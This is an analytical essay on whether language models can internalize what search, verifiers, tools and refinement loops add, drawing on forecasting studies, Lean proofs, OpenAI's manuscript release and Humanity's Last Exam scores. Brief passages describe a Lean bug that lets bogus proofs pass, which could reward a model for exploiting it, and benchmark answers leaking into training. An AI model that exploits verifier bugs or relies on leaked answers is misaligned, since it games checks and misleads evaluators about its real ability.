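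The experiment is harder on the model than a normal update would be, because the model is small, most of the facts contradict what it had learned, and it never sees the earlier facts again. Rehearsal, which mixes some material from earlier tasks into each new update, helps a great deal. In *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the model retained 84.8% of what it had learned in the first task after five further updates with rehearsal, compared with 19.3% without it.

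Even with rehearsal, the model recalled 31.0% of 3,000 facts after learning them in a series of updates, compared with 61.2% when it trained on all of them at once. In another series of six tasks, recall of newly taught material fell from 76% on the first task to 38% on the last. Part of that decline may be specific to the method, which keeps every weight within the rounding error of a compressed model and so leaves the weights less room to change after each update.

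Even a perfectly updated model would lack the newest facts, because collecting data and training take time. Suppose a developer updates a model every 30 days and needs ten days to train and test each version. The newest facts in the model are then between 10 and 40 days old. If someone publishes a random code every day, each update adds 30 codes to the model, but the latest ten are always missing. The internalization ratio is close to 1 for codes in the update and 0 for later ones. More frequent updates shorten the delay, which may be enough for pharmacy hours but not for football scores.

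### Whether prediction removes the limit

A model may also be able to predict an event it has never read about. This is consistent with the information argument when the event depends on things the model learned in training. Researchers usually grade such predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A lower score is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

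*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search or market prices. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models had error scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall share of "yes" results scored about 0.216, so the models' error was 11% to 15% lower. Newer versions did no better than older ones.

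The paper treats these questions as closing after every Claude model's training cutoff, but its list of cutoffs contradicts this. The questions closed from June 30, 2025 onwards, and three of the four models have cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026, so they may have seen some of the results. Only Opus 4.1, with an estimated cutoff of March 2025, was tested entirely on questions that closed after its cutoff. It had the best score of the four, which suggests that the small advantage over the base rate is real.

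Search-based systems do better, but most comparisons don't isolate the effect of search. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested an agent that searches the web on 400 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, the agent scored 73.3. A baseline that used only market prices and historical frequencies, with no language model, scored 69.9. The agent's advantage was clear on questions about data such as stock prices (62.7 against 58.3). On market questions it scored 83.8 against 81.5, a difference that could be chance.

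Those market prices are outside information, since they reflect what many traders have learned. A model given the price in its prompt isn't forecasting from its weights alone, even if it can't search. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its search-based system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

Direct comparisons on the same questions tested older models, and they show that retrieved text can make forecasts worse. In *ForecastBench* (2024), where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.130 with the crowd's forecast and 0.137 when it also had news articles, a difference well within the margin of error. Superforecasters scored 0.076. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) gave models up to ten news snippets per question. Forecasts improved for finance and sports but got worse for entertainment and technology, apparently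 because the models gave too much weight to recent or irrelevant news. Each category had only 25 questions.

Better forecasting can't remove the limit altogether. If the evidence available at the cutoff justifies a probability of 70% on a question, even a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.21. A search that finds evidence justifying 95% lowers the expected score to about 0.05.

### What a model can learn about searching

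A model can learn to search better even though it may not be able to internalize the facts that a search returns. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a forecaster's avoidable error into an information gap and a reporting gap. Training can reduce both the information gap, which comes from missing relevant evidence that was available, and the reporting gap, which comes from drawing the wrong probability from the evidence found.

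They used reinforcement learning to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model that could search a dated archive of news, read articles and run Python. It made forecasts for the same event on several dates, using only articles published by then, and its reward depended on the eventual result. The test events took place between March and May 2026, after those used for training. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and its most likely outcome was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. (These questions often have more than two outcomes, so the scale differs from the one above. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771.)

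To find the source of the improvement, Ye and colleagues swapped the evidence that different versions of the model had gathered. The trained model was better at both finding and interpreting evidence. It had internalized how to choose queries and judge sources, but it still needed the archive, so this is a gain at level 3.

Some models may already have part of this skill. Murphy made the agent keep a written summary of its evidence and its current probability. This raised the score by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have kept track of the evidence without being told to, though Murphy doesn't establish the cause.

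When a tool both finds and processes information, an experimenter can test how much of the gain a model could internalize. A vision model often receives a reduced copy of a picture, while an image tool works on the original. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) reruns the tool on the reduced copy, enlarged to the original size. If the tool still corrects the model's answer, the model's input already contained the necessary detail, and training might teach the model to use it. Otherwise, the model needs the original picture.

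An evaluator could test web search in a similar way, by restricting the search engine to pages published before the training cutoff and measuring how much of the gain remains. Better training could in principle provide that remaining gain without search, if the developer had access to those pages. The gain that depends on newer pages would require updating the model or searching again.

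## Checks from outside the model

A search engine adds facts to the prompt before a model answers, while a verifier checks the answer afterwards. The verdict may be as short as "yes" or "no". A system can use it to choose among several attempts, have the model try again, or select answers for training.

Some verifiers, such as proof checkers, compilers and test suites, compute their verdict from the question and the proposed answer alone. These two inputs determine the verdict, so in principle a model could work it out for itself. Other verifiers measure something in the world, such as the result of a laboratory test, a user's reaction or the running time of a program on real hardware. When the result depends on information that is in neither the weights nor the prompt, reasoning can't replace the measurement.

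Lean, the proof checker most widely used by mathematicians, dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A mathematician or a model writes a proof as computer code, and Lean checks that every step follows. Freer and Subramanian explain in *Lean* (2026) that a small trusted core does the checking, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how they found it.

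A model could go through the same steps in its chain of thought, but it would need an extremely low error rate. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). A model that misjudged one line in a million would misjudge about 13 of them.

Many checks mix computing and measuring. Running a test suite computes whether a program passes, but only the user knows whether the tests cover what they wanted. A program's speed could in principle be calculated from the chip's design, but a model would have to know the chip in great detail.

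### How much selection adds

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

and best-of-k reaches this rate with a perfect verifier. Selection can therefore make a model that is usually wrong almost always right, as long as p isn't zero.

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) provides data to test this formula. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with some extra training on similar problems, wrote short programs for graphics chips. An attempt succeeded if the program gave the right output and ran faster than a reference program, so the verifier both computed and measured. The main experiment used five tasks, with 64 attempts per task in each of two runs. The table gives the success rate, in percent, when the verifier picks the best of k attempts.

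| Attempts per task | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 53.3 | 72.4 | 89.5 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| Formula, if all five tasks are equally hard | 53.3 | 78.2 | 95.2 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Formula, if one task always succeeds and four succeed 41.6% of the time | 53.3 | 72.7 | 90.7 | 98.9 | 100.0 |

The measured rates for two and four attempts are about six points below what the formula gives for equally hard tasks. Unequal difficulty would produce this shortfall, because extra attempts add nothing on a task the model already solves every time. With two attempts, the shortfall equals the variance of the success rates across tasks, so 5.8 points implies a standard deviation of about 24 points. The last row is only an illustration, but its simple split comes within 1.2 points of every measured rate. Barnes also reports that the model solved one of the five tasks on every attempt.

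Five tasks are too few to estimate how often the model succeeds at this kind of programming. Barnes also ran the selection experiment on the benchmark's full evaluation set of 20 tasks, where 64 attempts were enough to succeed on 18. On one of the other two, the programs were always correct but never faster, because the reference already used a highly tuned library. On the second, the model never wrote a correct program. When p is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts.

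### Changing the weights instead

Barnes also used the verifier's results to adjust the weights, with one to five steps of reinforcement learning on the same five tasks. The best versions from three runs had an average success rate of 30.6%. Barnes compares this with the 100% that selection reached after 64 attempts and concludes that search works better than brief training.

This comparison is unfair to training, because 30.6% is the adjusted model's success rate on a single attempt. If it also had 16 attempts, each with a 30.6% chance of success on every task, the formula would give 99.7%. The true figure would probably be lower, since success on one task fell to 3.1% by the third step in one run.

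The proper comparison is with single attempts before training. The paper reports a success rate of 53.3% for these in the selection experiment but 39.8% in a later comparison on the same five tasks. Training therefore lowered the success rate by either 23 or 9 points, and the standard deviation across the three runs was 11 points.

Barnes's explanation is that the model started to repeat whatever had worked first, which was usually a mediocre program. The paper's direct test seems to be evidence against this explanation. The test scored 320 fixed programs by how improbable they were under the model, and the correlation between improbability and speed went from −0.20 to −0.28 during training. Unless the paper has the sign wrong, a negative correlation means that the model tended to assign higher probability to faster programs.

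The training was also very short, at 320 attempts. Barnes cites another project, TTT-Discover, that used about 50 steps and 25,600 attempts. The result therefore shows that a few steps of a standard method can do harm, but not that training can't build the verifier's feedback into the weights.

### What a mistaken verifier costs

The selection formula assumes a perfect verifier. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer that passes. Then

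share of accepted answers that are right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f).

If the model is right 10% of the time and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they can't raise accuracy above 69%, because the verifier doesn't separate the right answers it accepts from the wrong ones.

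| Wrong answers accepted | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 65% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 91% | 92% |
| 5% | 10% | 55% | 69% | 69% |
| 20% | 10% | 34% | 36% | 36% |

The cap is lower on harder problems. If the model is right only 1% of the time, a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers limits accuracy to 17%.

Even proof checkers can accept invalid proofs. Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean that let a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Such a bug hardly matters to a mathematician trying to write a real proof, but it matters more for a system that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever passes. Training on those attempts would reward the model for exploiting the bug.

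### A model's own judgment as the guide

A model can also check its own answers. Judging a complete answer can be easier than producing one, because the model can see how all the parts fit together. Stambler (2026) tested this in *P(Yes)* with logic puzzles that involved seating guests according to a list of clues or filling a 4 × 4 grid so that no symbol repeats in a row or column.

A search program showed Qwen3.8-27B a complete answer, asked whether every part was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. The model wrote no reasoning. In one puzzle, the starting answer put two guests in seat 2 and scored 0.14. Moving two guests at once gave the correct seating, which scored 0.80. Moving either guest alone would have left a conflict, so a search that changed one item at a time got stuck. That search solved 8 of 128 puzzles, up from 2 at the start. A search that could change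 several items together solved 30, after checking about 217 complete answers per puzzle.

On 51 of the smaller puzzles, Stambler scored every possible answer with the model, which separates the model's scoring errors from failures of the search. The highest-scoring answer was correct on only 21, so even a perfect search guided by this model would fail on 59%. More searching can also lower accuracy, since it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one that the model scores higher.

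Some models are better judges than others. With a 9-billion-weight Qwen model, the highest-scoring answer was correct on 12 of the 51 puzzles. Stambler also ran the search with four models that their developers had trained to make yes-or-no and multiple-choice decisions. On a shared set of 47 puzzles, the best of the four went from 10 solved to 35, and the worst went from 2 to 11.

The clues in the prompt are enough to solve these puzzles without outside information. The model could therefore in principle internalize the gain, either through training on the answers that the search finds or by reasoning in writing. Stambler kept the weights fixed, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gain the model could internalize through training.

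### Self-correction

Asking a model to review its answer and try again takes much less computation than a search, but early results were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 look for problems in its answers to GSM8K questions and then answer again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. It rose when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, but that check came from outside the model.

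A short calculation shows why a good model can lose by reviewing its work. Let the review repair a fraction r of the wrong answers and spoil a fraction s of the right ones. Accuracy changes by

(1 − p) × r − p × s.

At p = 95.5%, there are about 21 right answers for every wrong one. The review helps only if r is more than about 21 times s, so a model that changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones would have to correct over 42% of its wrong answers to keep its accuracy from falling.

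Later researchers trained models to check work, whereas Huang and colleagues had only prompted them to. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a model to grade written proofs, starting from proofs that human experts had scored. They then used the grader to train a model to write proofs and look for faults in its own work before finishing. This model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without a formal proof checker. In the BODHI experiment, models trained with reinforcement learning recovered more often from an irrelevant step in their reasoning, which also suggests that training can improve self-correction.

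People still did some of the checking on harder problems. *First Proof submissions*, which presents solutions to a set of research problems, describes passing work back and forth between OpenAI's model and ChatGPT for verification and style. For some problems, people then chose the best of a few attempts.

A second model's verdict can also be hard to interpret. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about new mathematical results from a stronger OpenAI model, called at least one of the high-profile ones "a serious hallucination". Only a more reliable check could show whether that result was wrong or Sol was unable to follow a valid argument.

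### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Those results were part of the largest test so far of how reliable AI-written mathematics is. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems.

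With so many failed attempts, someone or something had to judge which results were worth publishing, and even a small error rate would have mattered. If each group answers one problem, about 3,600 problems produced no published result. A filter that wrongly accepted one in a hundred of these failures would have let through about 36 failed results, or nearly one for every ten groups published.

Lean could check only some of the results. About 42% of the main results had Lean code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites OpenAI's repository. OpenAI warned at the time that results without such code might contain errors.

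The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others, in some cases correcting the statement of the result. The company says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae reports that outside experts found the error in the withdrawn papers. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, and the share with faults could be higher because few people had had time to read the manuscripts.

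Press coverage of the withdrawal doesn't make clear whether the three manuscripts had Lean code. They probably didn't, at least for the faulty argument, because Lean would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI had been more careful with a smaller release in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which the model turned every argument into Lean code.

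A manuscript can also contain an error even though its Lean code is correct, because Lean checks the code and not the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

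Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper assumes control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. These mismatches don't cast doubt on the theorem. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports, and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two different proofs. But if a developer trained a model on written proofs and counted each one as correct because its Lean translation passed, the verifier would accept some wrong answers.

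Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The proof covers all possible texts, including deliberately ambiguous ones, so it doesn't rule out useful comparisons in practice. For example, GPT-6 Astra found the mismatch between four and five derivatives in under four minutes after the researchers told it which lemma to examine.

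### Which parts of checking a model can learn

A model can learn to do computed checks, or to write answers that pass them. Before the selection experiment, Barnes had trained the model with reinforcement learning on 80 other programming tasks, using the same verifier. The trained model wrote correct programs 98.4% of the time, though on average they ran at only 0.87 times the reference speed. So few programs were incorrect that testing for correctness could add little by then. On the task where the model never wrote a correct program, there would have been no successes to train on.

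The independence of an outside check is harder to train into a model. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a separate verifier misses 5% of those errors. Only 0.5% of all answers are wrong and accepted. If the model instead checks its own work, and repeats the original misunderstanding in half of the wrong answers and so accepts them, that figure rises to 5%. Better training can make these repeated errors less common, but a user would still need another check to measure how often they occur. Anyone can check a Lean proof without trusting the model that wrote it.

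Measurements can teach a model general patterns, such as which kinds of program usually run fast. Barnes looked for this knowledge in the probabilities the model assigned to its own correct programs. Across five tasks and two runs, the most probable program beat the reference 50% of the time, a random one 59%, and the least probable one 80%. Timing the three least probable programs and keeping the fastest beat the reference every time. If the pattern held generally, a developer could time three programs instead of 64, but would still have to time those three.

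The evidence for this pattern is weak. The gap between 50% and 80% comes from three cases out of ten. When Barnes extended the test to 19 tasks, the least probable program did better than the most probable one on six of the eight tasks where attempts varied a lot, but on only three of the other 11.

Learning from timings on a few tasks didn't help with others either. After a short training on five tasks, the model succeeded on 7.5% of attempts at five different tasks, down from 17.5% before. That drop is uncertain, because another measurement of the model before training gave 36.9%.

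Wider experience might teach a model patterns that carry over better. A model that has seen millions of timings could become very good at predicting the next one, just as a model trained on many users' reactions can predict what most people will like. The model trained on reactions still can't know how a particular user will react if the reaction depends on something that person never mentioned. When a graphics chip with a different design comes out, the timing model's predictions may be wrong until someone runs programs on the chip and adds the timings to the training data or the prompt.

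## What trends in the gap between assisted and unaided scores can forecast

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model and then took away its search or tools. Few outsiders can run such experiments on a leading model, but developers often publish a model's scores both with and without tools. If the gap between the two scores shrinks from one generation to the next, the newer models may be internalizing what the tools used to do. Extending the trend would then give a date of parity, when the tools stop adding anything.

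That date depends heavily on how the forecaster measures the gap, and the gap can also shrink for reasons unrelated to internalization.

### Four measures

Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right alone and 90% with tools. Six months later, a successor trained with five times as much compute gets 90% alone and 97% with tools.

The simplest measure of the gap is the difference in percentage points, which falls from 20 to 7 in one generation. At that rate, the gap would close in about another half a generation.

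The odds ratio compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. At 90% there are nine right answers for each wrong one, and at 70% there are 2.33. For an assisted score A and an unaided score U, in percent,

odds ratio = [A ÷ (100 − A)] ÷ [U ÷ (100 − U)].

A value of 1 means that the tools add nothing. In the example, the value falls only from 3.9 to 3.6. Its logarithm, the natural quantity to extrapolate, falls from 1.35 to 1.28, and at that rate the tools would stop helping after 18 more generations. The two measures disagree because the successor made fewer mistakes without tools. Tools removed 20 of every 30 mistakes for the first model and 7 of every 10 for the second, so they were about equally useful to both.

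A third measure is how much more training compute would produce the same gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with help, and an unaided model would need an estimated compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′ ÷ C. In the example, the successor matches the assisted predecessor with five times the compute, so the tools' compute-equivalent gain is five, provided that nothing else about the training changed.

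The last measure is lag, the number of months until an unaided successor matches an assisted predecessor, which is six here. If a third model scores 97% alone after another six months, the lag will still be six months. Tools will still put their users half a year ahead, and a forecaster who looked only at lag would see no trend towards parity.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and usually couldn't calculate the compute-equivalent gain exactly, so they often settled for a lower bound. This only requires a small model with help to beat a larger one without it. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-weight model that could call tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was above 20. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above five.

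A compute-equivalent gain can be converted into a time lag. If training compute grows fourfold a year, making up a factor of 20 takes log 20 ÷ log 4, or about 2.2 years, and less if training methods also improve. But this assumes that more compute can produce the same gain. No amount of training could give a model today's date, which a calendar supplies, so on some questions "above 20" may mean that no amount of compute would be enough. Davidson and colleagues also didn't know how their estimates would change with scale. They mention that chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more, and a gap of that kind grows as models improve.

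### Humanity's Last Exam

The best recent series of scores with and without tools comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects. The questions are hard even for specialists and can't be answered by a quick web search. Without tools, the model may still write a chain of thought (level 2). With tools, it can search the web, open pages and run code (level 3).

Most of the earlier scores below come from a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' documents. The later ones come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the general-access version of a model. Anthropic also offers that model with fewer safeguards as Mythos 5.1. For Claude Opus 4.7, the assisted score comes from the listing AI Stats. The other score comes from There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which doesn't specify whether the model had tools.

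| Model | Released in 2026 | No tools | With tools | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 1.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 46.9 (conditions unclear) | 54.7 | 7.8 | 1.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By June | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 1.39 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June figures | June 9 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 1.26 |
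| Claude Mythos 5, September figures | June 9 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 | 1.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 1.19 |

The Mythos models, which include Fable 5.1, seem to support the proposal. Their gap almost halved between April and September, and the odds ratio also fell. A straight line through the April and September gaps reaches zero in early February 2027. A line that starts in June reaches zero around the beginning of March if it uses the September figures for Mythos 5, and in early May if it uses the June figures. The Opus models had gaps of 7.8, 8.1 and 7.0 points, and a line from the first to the last reaches zero in late 2028.

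In the Mythos models, the unaided score rose by 4.1 points while the assisted score rose by only 0.3. Internalization would produce this pattern, but Anthropic had also tightened the limits on the assisted runs. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of the April tests, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens with tools and condense its earlier text every 50,000 tokens. Fable 5.1 could use at most 1 million tokens, with no such condensing. Under the April rules, it might have scored higher with tools, leaving a wider gap.

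The questions left unanswered when assisted scores stuck near 65% do not all seem to be faulty or hopeless, because LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists a score of 70.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, as reported by its developer, Moonshot. That is 9.1 points above Fable 5.1's unaided 60.9%, a wider gap than in April. The two scores come from different developers' test conditions, but the same would be true of any forecast based on the best score of each kind.

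Independent tests can't yet replace the developers' own. The official leaderboard leaves out tools, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test by the company Artificial Analysis in which Claude Fable 5 scored 53% after refusing 9% of the questions. Comparing that score with Anthropic's assisted 64.5% would double the gap to 11.5 points. But if the refusals counted as wrong answers, the model got 58% of the remaining questions right, which is close to Anthropic's unaided figure. This series of independent scores may also end soon, since Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its legacy tests and uses a version called HLE-Diamond instead.

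### Lags

The same scores give a few lags. The first starts from Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5. Anthropic (2026) first reported an assisted score of 53.1% for this model, then lowered it to 53.0%.

| Assisted score to match | Unaided model that matched it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 53.0% | Mythos Preview, 56.8% | 2.0 |
| Opus 4.6, 53.0% | Opus 5, 56.6% (counting only Opus models) | 5.6 |
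| Opus 4.7, 54.7% | Opus 5, 56.6% (counting only Opus models) | 3.3 |
| Mythos Preview, 64.7% | None by September 1 | More than 4.8 |

The lag depends heavily on which successor is chosen. Mythos Preview matched Opus 4.6 after two months because it belonged to a new and more capable class, while the next Opus model to match it took almost six months. Mythos Preview had passed the assisted Opus 4.7's score nine days before Opus 4.7 came out, which would make the lag negative.

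Small differences in scores can also change the measured lag by months. Opus 4.8 scored 57.9% with tools. According to the June figures, Mythos 5 beat that score without tools on June 9. According to the September figures, Mythos 5 fell a tenth of a point short, and the first model to match the score without tools was Fable 5.1, 12 weeks later. With 2,500 questions, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about one point, though much of that error cancels when the models answer the same questions.

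Measuring the gap as a time lag also gives a different impression of the Mythos models than measuring it in percentage points. Their unaided score rose by about 0.85 points a month, so at that rate a successor would match the assisted Mythos Preview in mid-January 2027, nine months after Preview's release. The gap in points had halved by September, but the unaided score had risen by only about half of the original gap in five months.

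### Leaked answers

Anthropic's precautions against cheating affect the two scores differently. In the runs with tools, the company blocks websites known to discuss the exam, and another model checks the transcripts for answers that came from such sites. Confirmed cases count as wrong. The correction to Opus 4.6's score came from three extra cases found by a better detection method. But a model that recalls the same answer from training gets the point, with or without tools.

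The gap between assisted and unaided scores narrows when test answers leak into the training data. Suppose a model needs tools to answer 10 of every 100 questions, and the answers to five of those appear in the next model's training data. The gap falls from ten points to five, although the next model is no better at the calculations or research those questions were meant to require.

Tests with newer questions can also overlap with a model's training data. ArXivMath takes its problems from recent mathematics papers, and Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 49 problems from June 2026. The model's training data extends to the same month, and Anthropic hasn't ruled out that it includes some of the papers. Averaged over four runs, the model scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them, or 179 and 184 correct answers out of 196. That difference of five answers gives an odds ratio of 1.46, well above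 the 1.19 for Humanity's Last Exam, where the gap in points is larger.

### ARC-AGI and refinement loops

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes refinement loops, which use feedback to improve a program for one puzzle step by step. Typically a model proposes a program, the system runs it on the example pairs, and the model revises it until it produces the correct second grid for every pair. This is level 4 help, but the feedback comes from examples already in the prompt.

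| Model | Date | Alone | With a refinement loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | By December 2025 | 37.6% | About the same as Gemini 3 Pro's |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | – | 95% (public puzzles) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 89.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 90.0% | – |

The first two rows come from ARC Prize (2025), the organization behind the contest, and the 95% comes from the AI company Imbue (2026). The company Poetiq built the loop for Gemini 3 Pro. The loop multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.6 and raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. Poetiq announced the result on November 20, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). By the following June, Fable 5 had scored well above 54% without a loop, so the lag was at most 6.6 months and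 probably shorter.

By then the test had little room left to show a gap, because a loop could add at most ten points to Fable 5.1's score, however useful it was. Measuring improvement as a multiple of the original score has the same weakness. Imbue's loop multiplied Kimi K2.5's score by 2.8 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 1.8, but a model that already scores 60% can improve by a factor of at most 1.67.

The odds ratio avoids this limit but is very sensitive to faulty questions. A model that scores 90% alone and 94% with help has an odds ratio of 1.7. But if five questions in every hundred have a wrong official answer, the model had only five real mistakes to fix and fixed four of them. Excluding the faulty questions raises the odds ratio to 5.2. Such faults can be common. Experts who reviewed CritPt, a set of 71 physics problems, for Anthropic corrected 31 of the problem statements.

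Training on similar puzzles probably explains some of the unaided progress on ARC-AGI-2. The official test puzzles are private but resemble the public ones. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower and more thorough version of Gemini 3, matched the numbers in the grids to the correct colours, although the prompt didn't mention colours or the contest. ARC Prize believes that models are overfitting to the test but can't tell by how much.

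### What counts as unaided

The gap also depends heavily on which unaided model is used for comparison. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which is nominally unaided, scored 45%, so Poetiq's loop is 23 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro but only nine points ahead of Deep Think. According to TechTalks, Deep Think cost $77.16 per puzzle, compared with $30.57 for Poetiq's loop. On one puzzle that both Gemini versions solved, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000.

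A model can propose, check and revise answers in a long chain of thought, just as it would in an external loop. If a new model closes the gap between assisted and unaided scores this way, it has internalized the control of the search, as the chess model that wrote out its own search trees did, but it still does the search in text. To find out whether a model can do without the search, a forecaster has to compare models at the same token budget.

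Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a system uses a loop. ARC Prize expects developers to move general refinement methods "behind the API". A customer would then send one question, the developer's system would make and check several attempts, and the customer would receive one answer, so an apparent level 2 score would come from a level 4 system.

The outside scaffold can change too. If a team rewrites its prompts and code for every new model, the gap partly measures the team's skill. Keeping an old scaffold can also distort the gap, since it may work around weaknesses the new model no longer has. Poetiq's loop is one of the better cases for comparison. The Decoder reports that the loop reached 75% with GPT-5.2, and that Poetiq says it didn't adjust the loop for that model. But this result didn't come from the official private puzzles, so it can't simply extend the series from 31% and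 54%.

### Training a model to use tools

A gap can also change because a developer trained the model to use tools. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, a study from May 2026, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught two Qwen3 models to use Python while they reason about mathematics. They tested the models without Python as well, which makes it possible to see which of the two scores moved. These are the results for the 4-billion-weight model on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems:

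| Training | No tools | With Python | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 50.3 | −4.0 |
| Imitating solutions that use Python | 34.1 | 53.5 | 19.4 |
| Imitating a mix of solutions with and without Python | 49.0 | 53.0 | 4.0 |
| Full recipe, with reinforcement learning | 58.5 | 71.3 | 12.8 |

At first, the model scored lower with Python than without it, even though it rarely used Python (0.07 calls per attempt). Training it to imitate only solutions that used Python produced a large gap between assisted and unaided scores, mostly by sharply lowering the unaided score. Without Python, the model still wrote programs, made up their output and continued from there, and it ran out of tokens on 44% of attempts.

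The gap fell by 15 points between the second and third rows because the mixed training lowered the unaided score less. From those two rows alone, a reader might conclude that the model had internalized Python, but its unaided score was still lower than before any training. The full recipe then tripled the gap while raising the unaided score to its highest level.

The larger model, with 30 billion weights, shows the same pattern. Across five contests, its average unaided score rose from 67.1% to 72.8%, and its score with Python after training was 81.9%. The internalization ratio is therefore (72.8 − 67.1) ÷ (81.9 − 67.1), or 0.39. Over the same training, the gap on BeyondAIME went from −8 points to 11.5. Cheng and colleagues had no comparison model that practised the same problems without Python, so the unaided gain may come from the practice rather than from using Python.

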